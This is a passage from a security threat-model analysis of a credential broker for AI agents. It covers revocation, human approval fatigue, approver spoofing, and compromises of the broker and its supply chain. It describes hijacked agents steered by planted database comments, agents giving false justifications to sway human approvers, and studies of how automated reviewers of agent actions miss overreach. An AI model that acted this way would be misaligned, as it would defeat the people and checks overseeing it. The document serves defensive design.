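DPoP and mutual TLS fail against malicious code that copies both the token and its private key from the agent's memory. Key binding is therefore most useful against leaks through the model's context, logs and target services, where the token appears without its key.

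The security chip that Ganesan describes prevents malicious code from copying the key, so the code has to stay on the machine and request signatures there. The attacker's access therefore ends when the company shuts the machine down, whereas a copied key would keep working elsewhere.

Theft of the workload identity is worse, because the thief doesn't need the old token or its key. The thief creates a new key pair, presents the stolen identity to the broker, and asks for a token bound to the new key. The thief can then produce a valid proof each time the token is used, and can repeat the process until the identity expires.

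The broker could require the agent to use its identity's private key for the proofs as well. This prevents a thief from registering a different key, but a thief who steals the identity's key gains both the identity and the use of its tokens. The threat model should therefore state where the key is stored and which processes can use it.

### Revoking access

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. Hartman lists its failure as TM-2, revocation propagation failure. Stopping a thief through revocation takes three steps: someone has to detect the theft, someone or something has to revoke the credential, and the change has to reach every service that accepts it. The thief can use the credential until all three steps are complete or it expires, whichever comes first. METR's key had no expiry to end the theft, and detection took almost all of the three weeks.

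The last step can fail because services avoid querying the issuer on every call. Some check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they can't detect that the issuer has revoked it. Others query the issuer and cache the response. If a service caches it for five minutes, a revoked token can work for up to five more minutes. This delay doesn't matter for a one-minute token, which expires first, but it does for an access token that lasts 24 hours, like the one in the ID-JAG draft.

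A proxy can cut off an agent faster because every call passes through it. It can refuse the next call even if Slack would still accept the stored token. But it loses this advantage if it caches approvals, so a threat model should record how long the proxy keeps them.

If an administrator revokes only the access token that appeared in an alert, a thief who also has the refresh token can use it to get another access token. The OAuth standard for revocation recommends that revoking a refresh token also cancel the access tokens that came from it, but it makes the reverse optional. The administrator should therefore revoke the refresh token first.

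Some issuers replace the refresh token each time an application uses it. If both the broker and a thief hold a copy of the token, one of them will eventually present a token that the issuer has already replaced, and the issuer can then cancel the whole series. This reveals thefts that nobody has noticed. But two instances of the same broker can also trigger the cancellation if they refresh at the same moment, so they have to coordinate.

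The operations agent's four services differ in how access ends:

| Service | Lifetime | How to end access early |
|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch | At least 15 minutes, unless a policy ends access sooner | Deny every session that AWS issued before a chosen time |
| PostgreSQL | Any expiry time for the password, but open connections continue | Disable the login and close its connections |
| Jira | One hour for the access token, longer for the refresh token | Remove the app's access to the agent's account |
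| Slack | 12 hours if the app replaces its tokens regularly, otherwise no expiry | Revoke the token |

PostgreSQL is the easiest of these to get wrong because it checks a password's expiry time only at login. A thief who connects with a 60-second login can keep the connection open and read the health tables for hours. The broker, or a program that works with it, therefore has to close connections when the login expires.

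### Stopping the agent from asking again

Revoking every token achieves little if a hijacked agent can simply ask the broker for more, so the company also has to block the agent's identity. Removing the agent from SPIRE isn't enough, because the certificate it already holds remains valid until it expires. The policy decision point needs its own list of blocked agents and has to check it on every request. For the operations agent, a reasonable order is:

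1. Add the agent's identity to the blocked list, so that neither the agent nor a thief with its identity can get new tokens.
2. Make the proxy refuse the agent's existing broker tokens, which cuts off Jira and Slack.
3. Deny the AWS sessions already issued, disable the database login and close its connections.
4. Replace the stored Jira and Slack tokens if they may have leaked from the proxy's logs or responses (a break-in at the vault would require replacing every credential in it).
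5. Search each service's records for anything the attacker created.

Starting with the tokens would give the attacker time to obtain replacements. The company can automate the first three steps, and a timed drill will show how long they take. These steps are also easier if each agent has its own AWS role and accounts, since an administrator may hesitate to revoke a credential that ten other agents need. That hesitation may partly explain why owners revoke so few leaked credentials. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

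An attacker can use a stolen credential to create new access that still works after the credential is revoked. Help Net Security recommends looking for new keys, accounts and role assignments after replacing a leaked secret. In METR's incident, the attacker had added a login key to the machine, so replacing only the API key would have left a way back in. METR stopped the machine, kept a copy for investigation and replaced all the credentials on it.

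Before restarting the agent, the company also has to find out how the attacker took control. If the cause was a planted comment in the database, the agent will read the same comment again, even with a new identity and new tokens.

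## How human approval fails

If a hijacked operations agent asks for access outside its usual pattern, a person's approval may be the last check before CB4A issues the credential. That check fails if the request never reaches the person, they approve it without reading it, someone else answers in their place, or the agent then does something they didn't approve. These are all faults in the approval system, and each needs a different defence.

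### The three tiers

Hartman divides requests into three tiers. The examples here are for the operations agent:

| Tier | Requests | Who approves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, authorised in advance, consistent with past behaviour | The policy decision point, automatically | Reading CloudWatch metrics |
| 2 | Moderate risk, outside past behaviour | A person who answers a notification on their device | Reading an extra database table during an outage |
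| 3 | High risk, destructive or administrative | A person who also completes a hardware-backed login | Deleting a Jira project |

The Tier 3 login uses FIDO2 or WebAuthn, standards in which a private key on the approver's device signs a challenge. Hartman rules out texted or app-generated codes, which a person can be tricked into passing on.

Requests have to go to someone who understands them, and Hartman forbids sending them to a general queue. The approver is usually the owner of the agent or the service, so a request for billing data goes to the finance team. Outside working hours, the on-call engineer decides.

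Hartman gives conflicting rules for requests that nobody answers. In his description of Tier 2, the broker refuses them after five minutes by default, but in his routing table, it passes them to a manager or backup. Refusal could leave the operations agent without access during an outage. Passing the request on gives the decision to someone who may know less about the agent, and gives an attacker a second chance at approval. The threat model should record which rule the broker follows.

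CB4A's minimum version has no human approval. It approves any request that matches its policy, without comparing it with past behaviour. Hartman also calls CB4A's feature levels "tiers", so a vendor that claims to support "Tier 1" could mean either scheme.

### Requests wrongly classed as routine

Hartman combines misclassified requests and worn-down approvers in one threat, TM-4, which he rates high. They should be separate entries because a defence against one can make the other worse. Sending more requests to people catches more misclassified ones, but it also gives each approver more to read.

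Misclassification often happens because a rule names an action when the company cares about its effect. Suppose the operations agent needs approval to send anything outside the company. A rule written only for Slack would miss a Jira ticket that outside contractors can read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends tying approval to the capability an action needs, in this case sending data outside, whichever tool the agent uses. This works only if someone keeps an up-to-date record of who can read each channel and project.

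Lists of forbidden actions are a poor basis for deciding what a broker approves automatically. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A broker should instead list the actions it approves automatically, and either refuse everything else or send it to a person.

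Using a language model to classify actions is also unreliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model classify 100 unfamiliar tools from their names, descriptions and inputs. The model agreed with human reviewers on the main action for 90% of the tools, and on the full set of actions for 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on ordinary ones. Yan's system asks a person when the model is unsure, but a confident mistake can still get through. In CB4A, each request states the service, action and resource in separate fields, so an administrator can classify the common combinations in advance and there is less need for the model.

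### Eighty approvals a day

If a company has 20 agents that each make 200 requests a day, its broker handles 4,000 requests a day. If the broker escalates 2% of them, people have to review 80 a day. One approver working eight hours would get a request every six minutes on average, and a five-minute timeout would prevent them from batching requests. If one escalated request in 1,000 is hostile, the approver would see one about every 12.5 days.

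The best evidence on how people handle a stream of approval requests comes from coding agents. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands.

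In an experiment reported in the 2026 article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and changed one permission prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the approver in the example refused at the overall rate of 13.6%, they would approve about 25 of the 29 hostile requests they met in a year.

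An engineer protecting a real production system might do much better than the testers, who had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated reviewer that replaces these prompts. But the fall during the session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants approved each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and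 approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Other differences between the two designs may have contributed, so the result doesn't show that fewer prompts caused the extra approvals.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares a flood of agent requests to repeated login prompts, which an attacker can keep triggering until the user accepts one. This happened to an Uber contractor in 2022, after an attacker obtained the contractor's password. Someone who receives an unexpected login prompt can at least ask whether they just tried to log in, but someone approving agent requests doesn't have that clue, because agents start all of them.

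Some users respond to the volume of prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, and prompts that didn't explain an action's effect played a part in 31.

Fatigue can also cause misclassification. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If the broker adds every approved request to its record of normal behaviour, a few careless approvals could make a risky request look routine. Hartman doesn't specify whether approved requests enter that record, but they shouldn't without a separate review.

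### Limits, pauses and test requests

Hartman's main measures against fatigue are rate limits, pauses after a run of approvals, and test requests. He gives no numbers, but plausible settings show what each would do at 80 approvals a day:

| Measure | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten escalated requests a day from each agent | Limits a flood from one agent, since the average agent sends four; does not reduce the usual 80 | An agent that needs unusual access in an outage may reach its limit |
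| A 15-minute pause after every 20 approvals | Gives the approver about four breaks a day | With a five-minute timeout, requests from the first ten minutes of a pause expire unless someone else answers them |
| One test for every 100 real requests | Gives the approver something to refuse about every 1.25 days, ten times as often as a hostile request | Adds work, and approvers may learn to recognise the tests |

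Rate limits help, but an attacker may need only a few requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested a gateway that limited request floods, which still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

Test requests are the most useful of the three because they measure the approver's attention. Hartman describes them as harmless requests that the broker presents as suspicious, so an attentive approver should refuse them. The approver would see 24 tests in 30 days, and an approver who refused only three would be doing about as badly as Anthropic's testers. The broker must never issue a credential when a test is approved.

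An automated reviewer could screen requests before a person sees them. In the same experiment, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. This suggests a tired person adds very little to an automated check when the danger is obvious.

The reviewer does worse when the danger is less obvious. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A broker should therefore use it only to refuse requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

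People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, but they suggest that people read the plans. A broker could likewise ask users to approve everything a task needs at once, but one careless approval would then grant more access.

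### The agent's written justification

In TM-5, justification field gaming, a hijacked agent gives a false but persuasive reason for wanting access. Hartman says this threat leaves no residual risk if implementers follow the specification, because the policy decision point ignores the reason.

Hartman's claim holds only for automatic decisions. For Tier 2 requests, the same specification shows the approver the justification, along with the agent's identity, the action and the scope. A broker that follows it exactly will therefore show the attacker's text to the person who decides. The residual risk is that a false justification persuades the approver, and this risk will remain as long as the approver can see the justification.

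Anthropic made the opposite choice for its automated reviewer. It removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, which may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that had gone beyond their instructions.

The broker can provide some of the context a human approver needs. For example, the agent might write "Looking up the failing service", while the broker writes "Read the customer contact table for 60 seconds. This agent has not requested this table before." The broker can generate this description from the request's structured fields and its own records. If the program that starts the agent registers the agent's task, the broker can show that too.

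The description shown to the approver should cover more than the single request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user asked for and showing the combined consequence of the agent's actions. A request to open a Jira ticket looks different if the approver knows that the agent has just read customer records and that contractors can read the ticket. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether an action can be undone.

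Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of having trusted software write the description. With a simulated approver, the success rate of misleading explanations fell from 54% to 3%. When 15 language models acted as approvers, the share of attacks they caught rose from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the size of the benefit for a tired engineer is unknown.

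The main drawback is that someone has to write an accurate description for each kind of action and update it when the service changes. If the company still wants approvers to see the agent's explanation, the broker should show it below its own description and label it as unverified.

### Forged approvers and forged answers

In approver spoofing (TM-10), an attacker answers in the approver's place. Hartman says the attacker can do this by compromising the communication channel or intercepting a webhook, an automatic message from one service to another. Both methods work because the broker accepts an answer based on where it arrived, without checking who gave it.

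Hartman's defences include the hardware-backed login, signed answers and a separate dashboard where approvers can check a request. He lists only one residual risk, the physical theft of an approver's security key. That is reasonable for Tier 3, but his security section requires signed answers only for high-risk approvals. A Tier 2 approval may depend only on control of the approver's phone or account. Requiring a signature for Tier 2 as well would add a fingerprint check or key press to each of the 80 daily approvals, which is little extra work.

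The approver's answer also has to come through a channel the agent can't use. The operations agent posts to the on-call Slack channel, so the broker shouldn't accept a "yes" typed there. Kasselman and colleagues likewise don't accept confirmations inside an agent's own interface as authorisation. The server that issues tokens has to obtain the approval itself, for example through CIBA, a standard that lets it contact the user on a separate device. They acknowledge that CIBA doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises partway through a task.

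Signatures don't help if an attacker can add themselves as an approver in the broker's records. Someone who can register a new key for an engineer, or change the on-call schedule, could receive approval requests and sign valid answers. Hartman's entry for TM-10 doesn't mention these records, but they belong in the threat model's list of assets, and changing them should require at least as much proof as a Tier 3 approval.

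### What happens after approval

In CB4A, a human approves a credential's scope and lifetime but doesn't see exactly how the agent will use it. If an engineer allows the agent to post in one Slack channel for 60 seconds, the agent can post any message there, or several. Even if the broker showed the approver a draft, the agent could send something else.

Human approval can fail because the check and the action happen at different moments, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In research on the security of coding agents, Rashidi lists four root causes, one of which is permission that a system checks once and then trusts indefinitely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that several deployed systems, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to a tool rather than to the literal command.

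The broker can close most of this gap by storing the complete request, showing it to the approver, and then sending the stored copy itself. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes such a system, in which the agent can continue with other work while it waits. An action that needs individual approval should therefore go through the proxy, even if the service supports minting.

A stored request can still become out of date. Suppose an engineer approves closing a Jira ticket, and a customer reports the same fault again before the broker sends the request. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes each approval valid for one use and cancels it if the target, the value or the relevant state has changed. The drawback is that people have to approve some requests twice, especially when they are slow to answer.

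Online payments already use this principle. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European rules require the code authorising a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator goes further by letting the target service check the approval itself:

1. The authenticator, a program that holds the agent's keys where the agent can't read them, checks the agent's signed mandate, which also lists the actions that need fresh approval.
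2. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary of it to the approver's device.
3. The approver's passkey, a private key used for logins, signs a fingerprint of a record that contains the exact action, the service and a single-use challenge from the service.
4. The service checks the signature and the record, then issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

An attacker without the passkey can't forge the approval or reuse it for another action. However, the service has to limit the token in step 4 to the approved action, or the agent could use it for something else. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey doesn't display what it signs, so the approver also has to trust the summary. The signature doesn't reduce approval fatigue, and the approver never sees an action that the mandate wrongly treats as routine.

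The largest drawback is that services such as Jira and Slack would have to accept these approvals. Until they do, the company's own proxy could check the approver's signature before sending the stored request. This gives much of the same protection, as long as the proxy is secure.

For the operations agent, the on-call engineer could approve an exact Jira ticket or Slack message, because both already go through the proxy. Access to an extra database table is harder to approve so exactly, because the agent connects to PostgreSQL directly, so the engineer can approve only a login. That login should cover one table, and the broker should close its connection after a minute. If the table holds customers' contact details, a minute is long enough to copy all of them, so a separate program should instead run the one query the engineer approved and return only its result.

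## Compromise of the broker itself

An attacker who takes over the broker can use every credential it holds, for every agent in the company, whereas one who takes over the operations agent can use only the access that the broker approves for that agent. Hartman calls the credential delivery point the highest-value target in his architecture, and its compromise (TM-1) is the only one of his eleven threats that he rates critical. He expects attackers to get in through a flaw in the broker's code or through malicious code in software it depends on. A threat model also needs entries for malicious administrators, for requests crafted to mislead the policy decision point (TM-8) and, if an outside company hosts the broker, for failures to isolate its customers from one another.

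### A poisoned dependency: LiteLLM

A broker includes code from many outside packages, and malicious code in any of them can run with the broker's access. The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began with Trivy, a security scanner for software. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used a Trivy project service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy whenever it built a release. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the build installed Trivy without specifying a version, and that the malicious copy stole the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes Trivy only as the suspected origin of the attack.

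On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what they found, and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital reported in an alert that they were quarantined at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check for the malware, and a company assessing its exposure should use that later cutoff.

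The March attack didn't affect companies that ran LiteLLM's official container image, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies and didn't install the PyPI packages. That image runs the gateway, where a company would have concentrated its keys. The malware took whatever credentials it found on machines that had installed the package, including many build servers. The attack is therefore better evidence against leaving keys on many machines than against gathering them in a broker, although Hartman presents it as a result of concentrating keys in one process.

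A second attack that year is more worrying for brokers. LiteLLM reports that on 21 October its own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on PyPI and as a container image. The malware stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely. The company had already rebuilt the pipeline after March with isolated environments and stronger checks, and had begun signing its images. A signature check wouldn't have protected customers, because the compromised pipeline had signed the release.

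All three malicious versions disappeared within a day, so a company that waited a week before installing new releases would have avoided them. Restricting the broker's outgoing connections would also help, since the March malware had to send the data it collected to an outside domain. Hartman recommends this restriction in his design section but requires it in his security section. The restriction protects a proxy less well, because the proxy has to reach Slack, and malware could post stolen keys to the attacker's own Slack workspace.

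### Where the figure of 500,000 comes from

Hartman writes that the campaign stole more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. He cites no source for that sentence and doesn't say who made the estimate or how. For the attack itself, he cites a news article in Infosecurity Magazine and LiteLLM's notice, which contains no count of victims. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gives 500,000 as the number of stolen credentials, which is a different claim because one person or program can have many credentials.

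Later counts have a clearer basis. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock, a security company, examined an archive of 433,909 stolen files. These included 118,829 dumps from build servers, which it tied to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The pipeline figure may be a count of files, because it almost equals the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, only 27% of which were dumps from build servers.

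A threat model that cites this attack should use the figure of about 2,500 organisations, which two companies reached, and leave out the 500,000.

### Flaws in the broker's own code

LiteLLM also disclosed several flaws in its gateway during 2026. One was an SQL injection, which lets an attacker put text in a request that the database then runs as part of a command. It was in the code that verifies callers' API keys, which runs before a caller is authenticated. LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. That range includes 1.83.0, the clean release it published after the March attack, so a company that upgraded to that version to avoid the malware still had this flaw.

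Another flaw could let callers who hadn't logged in access the gateway's management functions by changing the part of a web request that names the site, but only under three specific conditions. On a broker, management functions may include adding credentials and changing policy, so the broker should offer them only on a network that agents can't reach.

Fixing such flaws quickly conflicts with waiting a week before installing a release. LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately at first, because attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from a published fix before users have upgraded. A company could hold back ordinary releases but install urgent security fixes as soon as it has compared the code with the previous version. It would still be exposed to a malicious release disguised as an urgent fix.

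### Crafted input to the policy engine

The policy decision point has to read requests that a hijacked agent may have written. If the decision point inserts the name of the requested Jira project into the text of a rule and then evaluates that text, a name with symbols that have special meaning in the rule language could change the rule so that it approves a request it should refuse. Hartman calls this threat TM-8, policy engine injection, and rates it medium to high.

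This is the same kind of fault as SQL injection, and Hartman proposes the standard defence, in which the broker converts each field of the request to a fixed data type before evaluating any rule and never builds rules by joining pieces of text. He considers the remaining risk low if the implementation is correct.

This is reasonable for injection, but the broker can read a value correctly and still interpret it differently from the target service. For example, a PostgreSQL database can contain two tables called "health" in different schemas (named groups of tables). If the policy allows "health" without naming the schema, the agent's login might give access to the wrong table. The broker should therefore convert each name to the service's own unique identifier and use that identifier in both the decision and the credential.

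Rules can also go wrong without an attacker. In February 2026, LiteLLM updated its list of models but not a second copy that its access rules relied on, and for about three hours the gateway refused requests that a rule allowed. An outdated copy of a list of blocked agents would instead let an attacker in.

TM-8 doesn't require access to the agent's machine, because a planted comment can influence any value the language model chooses. The operations agent needs only a few combinations of service, action and resource, so its program can offer the model a fixed list. A tester should still send malformed requests directly to the policy decision point, because malicious code on the agent's machine could bypass that list.

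### A malicious administrator

None of Hartman's eleven threats covers an administrator who abuses their position. They could approve access by changing the policy, register their own security key as an approver's, copy a backup of the vault, or install a version of the credential delivery point that keeps a copy of every key. An outsider who steals an administrator's account can do the same, so one entry can cover both.

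Some employees can read credentials without administrative rights over the broker. In March 2026, LiteLLM fixed a bug that could copy callers' authorization headers, including API keys, into usage logs and monitoring data. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could have read those headers.

CB4A requires two people to authorise emergency access that bypasses the policy decision point. This access ends after 30 minutes by default, and a review follows. A company should apply the same two-person rule to changing the policy, registering approvers, exporting the vault and installing new broker code. The rule matters most for new code, which can remove every other check. It causes delays when only one engineer is available, and it fails if the second person approves a request without reading it.

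### Hosted brokers and the theft from Drift

In the hosted version of CB4A, the customer runs only the local identity service beside its agents. The provider runs the policy decision point, the credential delivery point, the vault and the audit log, and its staff become additional administrators whom the customer can't supervise. Hartman requires the provider to isolate each customer's policy engine and vault, but he doesn't list a failure of that isolation as a threat. For example, a database lookup that omits the customer's identifier could return another customer's token.

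An attacker who breaks into the provider may not need such a flaw. Drift, Salesloft's chatbot for company websites, wasn't a broker for AI agents, but it stored OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' other services. Mandiant, a security company, investigated the theft of these tokens. According to its findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that when Salesloft published these findings in September, it had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

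*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and customer records. The attacker then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials, so one stolen token could expose several more credentials. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email feature to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

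Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) points out, didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Google warned the public on 26 August and two days later extended the warning to every service connected to Drift. A customer that relied on public notices therefore lost six days in which it could have searched its exported data for stolen passwords and keys.

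Revocation also depended on how each customer had connected its services. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens by replacing the client keys it managed centrally. But customers who had given Drift an API key had to revoke that key themselves at the service that issued it. A customer of a hosted broker should therefore keep its own list of the credentials the provider holds and make sure it can revoke each one without the provider's help.

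Mandiant confirmed that Salesloft had separated Drift from its main product, where the investigation found only limited reconnaissance. The separation kept the theft within Drift, but it didn't protect the customers who shared that service. Checking where each call came from could have protected many of them. Drift's genuine calls came from a published list of network addresses, while the attacker used other addresses, many belonging to the anonymity network Tor. If a customer's Salesforce account had accepted Drift's token only from the published addresses, the attacker would have had to send calls through Drift's own systems.

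### Does separating policy from delivery contain a break-in?

Hartman separates the policy decision point from the credential delivery point so that "compromise of one does not yield the other". This protects what each component stores, but an attacker who controls one can still use it to exploit the other.

An attacker who controls the policy decision point can't read any long-lived key, but can sign approvals that the credential delivery point accepts. If the attacker also controls one agent, they can approve any request from that agent and receive a working token. They can repeat this for every service in the vault until someone notices. They may not even need an agent, because Hartman doesn't require the credential delivery point to independently check the agent's signed request.

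Human approval doesn't reliably stop this attacker either. In Hartman's table of trust boundaries, riskier requests would still need a person's approval. But the policy decision point decides which requests need approval, so the attacker can sign a decision that classes a destructive request as routine.

The credential delivery point is the more dangerous of the two to compromise. It has permission to read the vault, and nothing in CB4A requires the vault to check for an approval before releasing a key. An attacker who controls the delivery point can therefore get keys without an approval, even though they can't forge one. The residual risk that Hartman names, a key briefly in memory, assumes an attacker who can only observe. An attacker who can run code there can request every key the delivery point is allowed to read, so erasing keys quickly makes little difference.

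| Attacker controls | Can | Cannot | A check that would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy decision point | Approve any request, including ones that should go to a person | Read long-lived keys | The credential delivery point verifies the agent's request and any human approval, and enforces a fixed limit for each agent |
| Credential delivery point | Read and use every key the vault releases to it | Sign approvals | A separate service authorises each decryption |
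| Both | Everything in the two rows above | – | Hardware that never releases its keys |

For example, the fixed limit in the first row would stop the operations agent from ever receiving access to the billing system, whatever the policy decision point signed. Hartman's rule that the credential delivery point must never make policy decisions seems to forbid such a limit. The threat model should allow an exception, because a short list that rarely changes is much simpler than a policy engine and harder to attack.

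The separation is still worthwhile. The policy decision point is easier to attack because it handles input from agents, but a flaw there doesn't reveal long-lived keys. After such a break-in, the company has to revoke the tokens the broker issued and check what the attacker did with them, but it doesn't have to replace every key in the vault. The separation can also help the company detect an attacker in the credential delivery point, by checking the vault's record of reads for any without an approval.

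### Limiting what a break-in yields

A hardware security module is a device that uses a key on a program's behalf without revealing it. CB4A puts one behind the vault, but how much this helps depends on the credential. GitHub apps, for example, request tokens by signing with a private key, and the hardware can do the signing. An attacker who compromised the credential delivery point could request signatures during the break-in but couldn't copy the key. A Slack token has to leave the hardware, because the broker sends the token itself to Slack. For such tokens, the hardware protects only the key that encrypts the vault, so someone who steals a disk or a backup can't read the vault.

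For the operations agent, the best use of the hardware is to protect the credential for the database account that creates logins, the most powerful credential the broker holds for this agent. PostgreSQL can authenticate that account with a certificate whose private key stays in the hardware. An attacker could still create extra logins during a break-in, so the company would have to look for them afterwards.

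To protect tokens that must leave the hardware, the company can have a separate service authorise each decryption:

1. The vault stores each credential in encrypted form, and a separate decryption service controls the keys that decrypt them.
2. The credential delivery point sends this service the encrypted credential, the agent's signed request and the signed approval.
3. The decryption service checks that both signatures are valid, that the approval is recent and unused, and that this agent may use this credential.
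4. It decrypts that one credential, which the credential delivery point uses and then erases.

An attacker who controls only the credential delivery point can now obtain just the credentials that agents request during the break-in. If a company's agents use 30 of its 200 keys in an hour, and the company removes the attacker after that hour, the attacker gets 30 keys. After a week, the attacker may have nearly all of them, so this defence depends on quick detection. It also slows down a proxy, which has to request a decryption for every call unless it keeps tokens in memory between calls, where an attacker could find them.

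Separate vaults limit the damage only if each has its own credential delivery point and administrators. If a single delivery point can read four vaults, compromising it exposes as much as if all the credentials were in one vault. A sensible division puts credentials that can create other credentials, such as the database account, in one vault, and tokens for everyday services such as Slack in another.

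Storing fewer refresh tokens also helps. Atlassian issues one for Jira only if an application requests access that continues while the user is away. The operations agent needs one because it works at night. For the company's other agents that work only when a user is present, the broker can store just the access token and have the user sign in again when it expires.

### One broker compared with 200 scattered keys

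Suppose a company has 50 agents with four long-lived keys each, and each agent has a 10% chance of compromise in a year. On average, attackers compromise five agents a year and obtain 20 keys.

With a broker, the same five compromised agents expose about five short-lived tokens, if each holds one token at the time. But an attacker who breaks into the broker obtains all 200 keys. If the yearly chance of this is *q*, the company exposes an average of 5 + 200*q* credentials a year. The average reaches 20 when *q* is 7.5%.

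More generally, if each agent has *k* keys and a yearly chance *p* of compromise, the averages are equal when

*q* = *p* × (1 − *w*/*k*)

where *w* is the harm from each agent compromised behind the broker, measured in long-lived keys. The calculation above sets *w* to 1, which treats a short-lived token as being as harmful as a long-lived key. If the token does no harm at all, the broker breaks even at 10%, the same chance as a single agent. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. A company that doubles its agents therefore doesn't need a more secure broker to break even on average, but it does double the loss from a single break-in.

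| Yearly chance of a break-in at the broker | Average number of credentials exposed in a year | Chance of losing all 200 keys at least once in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 10% |
| 2% | 9 | 18% |
| 7.5% | 20 | 54% |
| 15% | 35 | 80% |

Even when the average yearly loss is the same with and without a broker, the worst years can be very different. Without a broker, if attackers compromise agents independently, the company has only about a 2.5% chance of losing 40 or more keys in a year, and almost no chance of losing all 200. With a broker that has a 7.5% chance of being compromised each year, the company loses only a few short-lived tokens in most years, but about once every 13 years it loses all 200 keys and has to replace them while its agents sit idle. A company that couldn't survive that year should not accept the broker just because the averages match.

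Dividing the keys equally among four brokers reduces the loss from one break-in to 50 keys. If each broker has a 7.5% yearly chance of compromise, the average number of keys lost per year stays the same, but the chance of at least one break-in in a year rises to 27%. The 27% figure is correct only if the break-ins are independent, and they may not be, because four copies of the same software could all install the same poisoned release.

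The count also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Agents often run the same software, so one malicious package could expose many agents' keys at once even without a broker. This makes the broker look worse by comparison than it is.
- A hijacked agent can request a token for each of its four services. The five compromised agents would then expose 20 tokens, and the broker would break even only because a short-lived token is less harmful than a long-lived key.
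- Keys differ in value, and several agents may share one. The broker also adds powerful credentials of its own, such as accounts that create logins.
- An attacker in a proxy can read the data that passes through it as well as the keys.
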